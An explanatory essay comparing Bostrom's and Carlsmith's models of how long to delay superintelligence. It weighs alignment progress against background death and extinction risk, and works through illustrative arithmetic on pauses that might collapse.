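A wait of nine or fifteen years is still longer than most proposed pauses. Bostrom gets shorter waits from a more detailed model, in which alignment research speeds up once developers have the dangerous system to study, then slows down once the easy problems are solved. In one version, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.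 All three pauses end exactly when research slows down, so their lengths depend heavily on Bostrom's guesses about when that happens.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly until they have the system and then pause briefly before using it fully. Greenblatt and Larsen also want companies to save most of their lead for just before a handoff, though they worry much more than he does about the risks of reaching that point.

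### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Bostrom also varies how people value the years they might gain. With a starting risk of 50% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 if people care 3% less about each successive year. It falls to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people also value extra years less the more they already have. None of these changes affects the best wait as much as the speed of research does.

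A medical breakthrough before the launch would matter more. If the death rate fell to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the 6.3-year pause for a starting risk of 80% would grow to 18 years. If the death rate instead doubled when the system arrived, the pause would shrink to 2.6 years. A reader objected that Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough could change the timing considerably but never estimates how likely one is.

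Developers could also use safety tests to decide when to launch. Bostrom models a test that more dangerous systems fail more often, with a new test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, at slightly higher risk, because developers stop waiting when a system keeps passing. This supports ending a pause when a system meets a safety standard instead of on a fixed date, provided that developers act on the test results.

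The best launch date also varies by person. An old or seriously ill person may not live through a ten-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor a shorter delay, since they have less to lose and cannot wait as long. He adds that an old person might still prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

### Carlsmith's lower death rate

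Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is much too high. He uses 0.75%, or roughly 60 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, though he says he hasn't fully tracked down why the two figures differ.

The difference comes from how Bostrom simplifies ageing. If everyone had the same chance of dying each year, an average of 40 remaining years would require a chance of one in 40, or 2.5%. About 200 million people would then die each year, but Bostrom's own paper puts the number at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. The actual chance is very low for most people and rises steeply in old age. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a pause of a few years, but it becomes too low for a pause of several decades, because today's population would grow old during it.

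For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith uses a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or about 10% over a century. An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. The table applies Bostrom's formula to all three rates, assuming that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the last row, a successful launch removes the background risk entirely.

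| Background risk | Yearly rate | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| Individual deaths (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Existential catastrophe (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

Long waits, such as 38 years, assume that research keeps removing a tenth of the risk every year for decades. Carlsmith expects the easiest gains to come early, so he doesn't recommend waiting that long. He argues that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose survival counts. He thinks this is "quite easy to achieve" for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He concludes that a world able to start and stop a pause sensibly would probably delay superintelligence by several years.

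He mainly worries that the background risk, especially from biological weapons, might rise during the pause. But the years just after a successful launch might also be dangerous, in which case a delay would do less harm than the formula implies.

The choice of death rate matters much less if alignment research is fast. If research halved the risk every year, starting from 50%, the best delays would be 3.9, 5.7 and 8.4 years for the three rates. Someone who expects rapid progress can therefore support a pause of about four years without settling the dispute between Bostrom and Carlsmith.

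### Counting future generations

Counting future generations justifies a longer delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing and ordinary deaths would not. If they count for a great deal, the 60 million deaths a year become a small part of the comparison, and the most important background risk is the 0.1%.

In Bostrom's model, even a modest concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran the model on the assumption that people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today would still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

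Oliver Habryka argued in the same discussion that Bostrom had largely determined his answer by leaving out future people. By the same reasoning, he wrote, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from this outlook, not defending it as correct, and that it might be part of a more complete view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

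Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. But even counting future people, it can make sense to go ahead before the risk is zero. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish decision-makers should accept even more.

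Faster progress may also help future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general can lower the total risk of catastrophe, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage and a richer society will pay more for safety. They make exceptions for cases where policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds to the danger. Their result is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that slowing AI alone would be a mistake.

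### A pause that might collapse

Bostrom's formula and Carlsmith's simple comparison both assume that the pause works. But rivals may defect, or unused chips and methods may cause a jump in capability when the restrictions end. A fair comparison has to include the chance of either.

Suppose that handing alignment to AI now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A three-year pause that holds lowers the risk to 15%, because researchers have time to test the AI. A pause that collapses raises it to 35%, because a less careful developer then hands over in a hurry. Three years at Carlsmith's 0.1% add 0.3 percentage points of background risk either way. If *c* is the chance of collapse, the total risk of pausing is about

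*0.3 + 15 × (1 − c) + 35 × c = 15.3 + 20c*

Pausing carries less total risk than the 30% from not pausing as long as *c*, the chance that the pause collapses, is below 73.5%. A pause can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, because a successful one removes 14.7 percentage points of risk and a failed one adds only 5.3. At a 50% chance of collapse, the total risk with a pause is 25.3%.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last two rows.

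| Change to the example | Pause is better if the chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| Handing over now carries a 20% risk | 23.5% |
| Handing over now carries a 40% risk | Any chance |
| A pause that holds lowers the risk to 5% | 82% |
| A pause that holds lowers the risk only to 25% | 47% |
| A collapse raises the risk to 50% | 42% |
| Background risk is 0.75% a year | 64% |
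| Background risk is 2.5% a year | 37.5% |
| All three AI risks are half as large | 72% |
| All three AI risks are twice as large | 74% |

The risk of handing over now seems to matter most, but this is partly misleading, because someone who thinks an immediate handoff is fairly safe will usually think a later one is safer too. The last two rows vary all three AI risks together, and the result hardly changes. So two people can disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and still agree about the pause. They are more likely to disagree about the pause if they differ on what share of the risk three years of research would remove, how much harm a collapse would do, or how likely a collapse is.

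This stops being true when the AI risks are close to the background risk. If all three AI risks were a fiftieth as large, even a pause that was certain to hold would gain nothing, because the 0.3 points of background risk would cancel the benefit.

Someone who shares Belrose's worries about stalled research and a sudden jump would choose very different figures. If a pause that holds lowers the risk only to 28%, and one that collapses raises it to 50%, pausing is better only if the chance of collapse is below about 8%, and few international agreements are that reliable.

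The figures also depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause until its lead runs out. This kind of pause involves little that could collapse, but a company with a four-month lead can't expect to halve the risk in that time. A treaty could allow enough time to halve it, but could also do more harm if it failed.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

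Nobody has measured any of these risks, and even Greenblatt's estimates are personal judgements. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers and writes that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves. But Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent. A threshold such as 73% is still useful, because a government can often judge whether an agreement is more or less reliable than that without knowing its exact chance of collapse.

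The example also treats the chance of collapse as unrelated to the danger of AI, when both may have the same causes. Rivals who distrust each other are more likely both to break an agreement and to rush a handoff. One way to illustrate this is with two equally likely worlds whose risks average out to those in the original example.

| | Rivals cooperate | Rivals are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of handing over now | 20% | 40% |
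| Risk after a pause that holds | 5% | 25% |
| Risk after a pause that collapses | 21% | 49% |
| Chance of collapse | 20% | 80% |
| Total risk of pausing | 8.5% | 44.5% |

Pausing carries an average risk of 26.5%, still below 30%. But it more than halves the risk in the cooperative world and raises it in the hostile one. A government that could find out which world it was in, for example by first negotiating a smaller agreement, would do better than one that relied on the average.

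A deeper objection is that it may be wrong to measure extinction and individual deaths on the same scale. One reader pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, the reader argued, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares about humanity's future, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

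This dispute matters less for a three-year pause than for a thirty-year one. At Carlsmith's rate, about 2.25% of people would die during a three-year pause. Even if each percentage point of those deaths counted as much as a percentage point of extinction risk, the highest acceptable chance of collapse would fall only from 73.5% to 64%. Over thirty years, more than a fifth of the people now alive would die, so anyone defending a pause that long has to decide how to weigh those deaths against extinction.

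A very high standard for resuming development, such as the formal proof Carlsmith warns against, can cause a similar problem. He says some supporters of restraint write as if restraint were worthwhile even when the risk from misaligned AI is 1% or less. Suppose researchers had reduced that risk to 1% and a proof would take another 50 years. If the risk of other existential catastrophes is 0.1% a year, waiting for the proof would add nearly a 5% chance of one of them to remove a 1% risk from AI.

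A pause could also drag on without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the pause is due to end, one more year may seem harmless, especially if the people in charge are neither very old nor very ill. A regulator would find it harder to keep postponing if it had to state how much risk it expected the next year of research to remove, and later report whether the research had done so.
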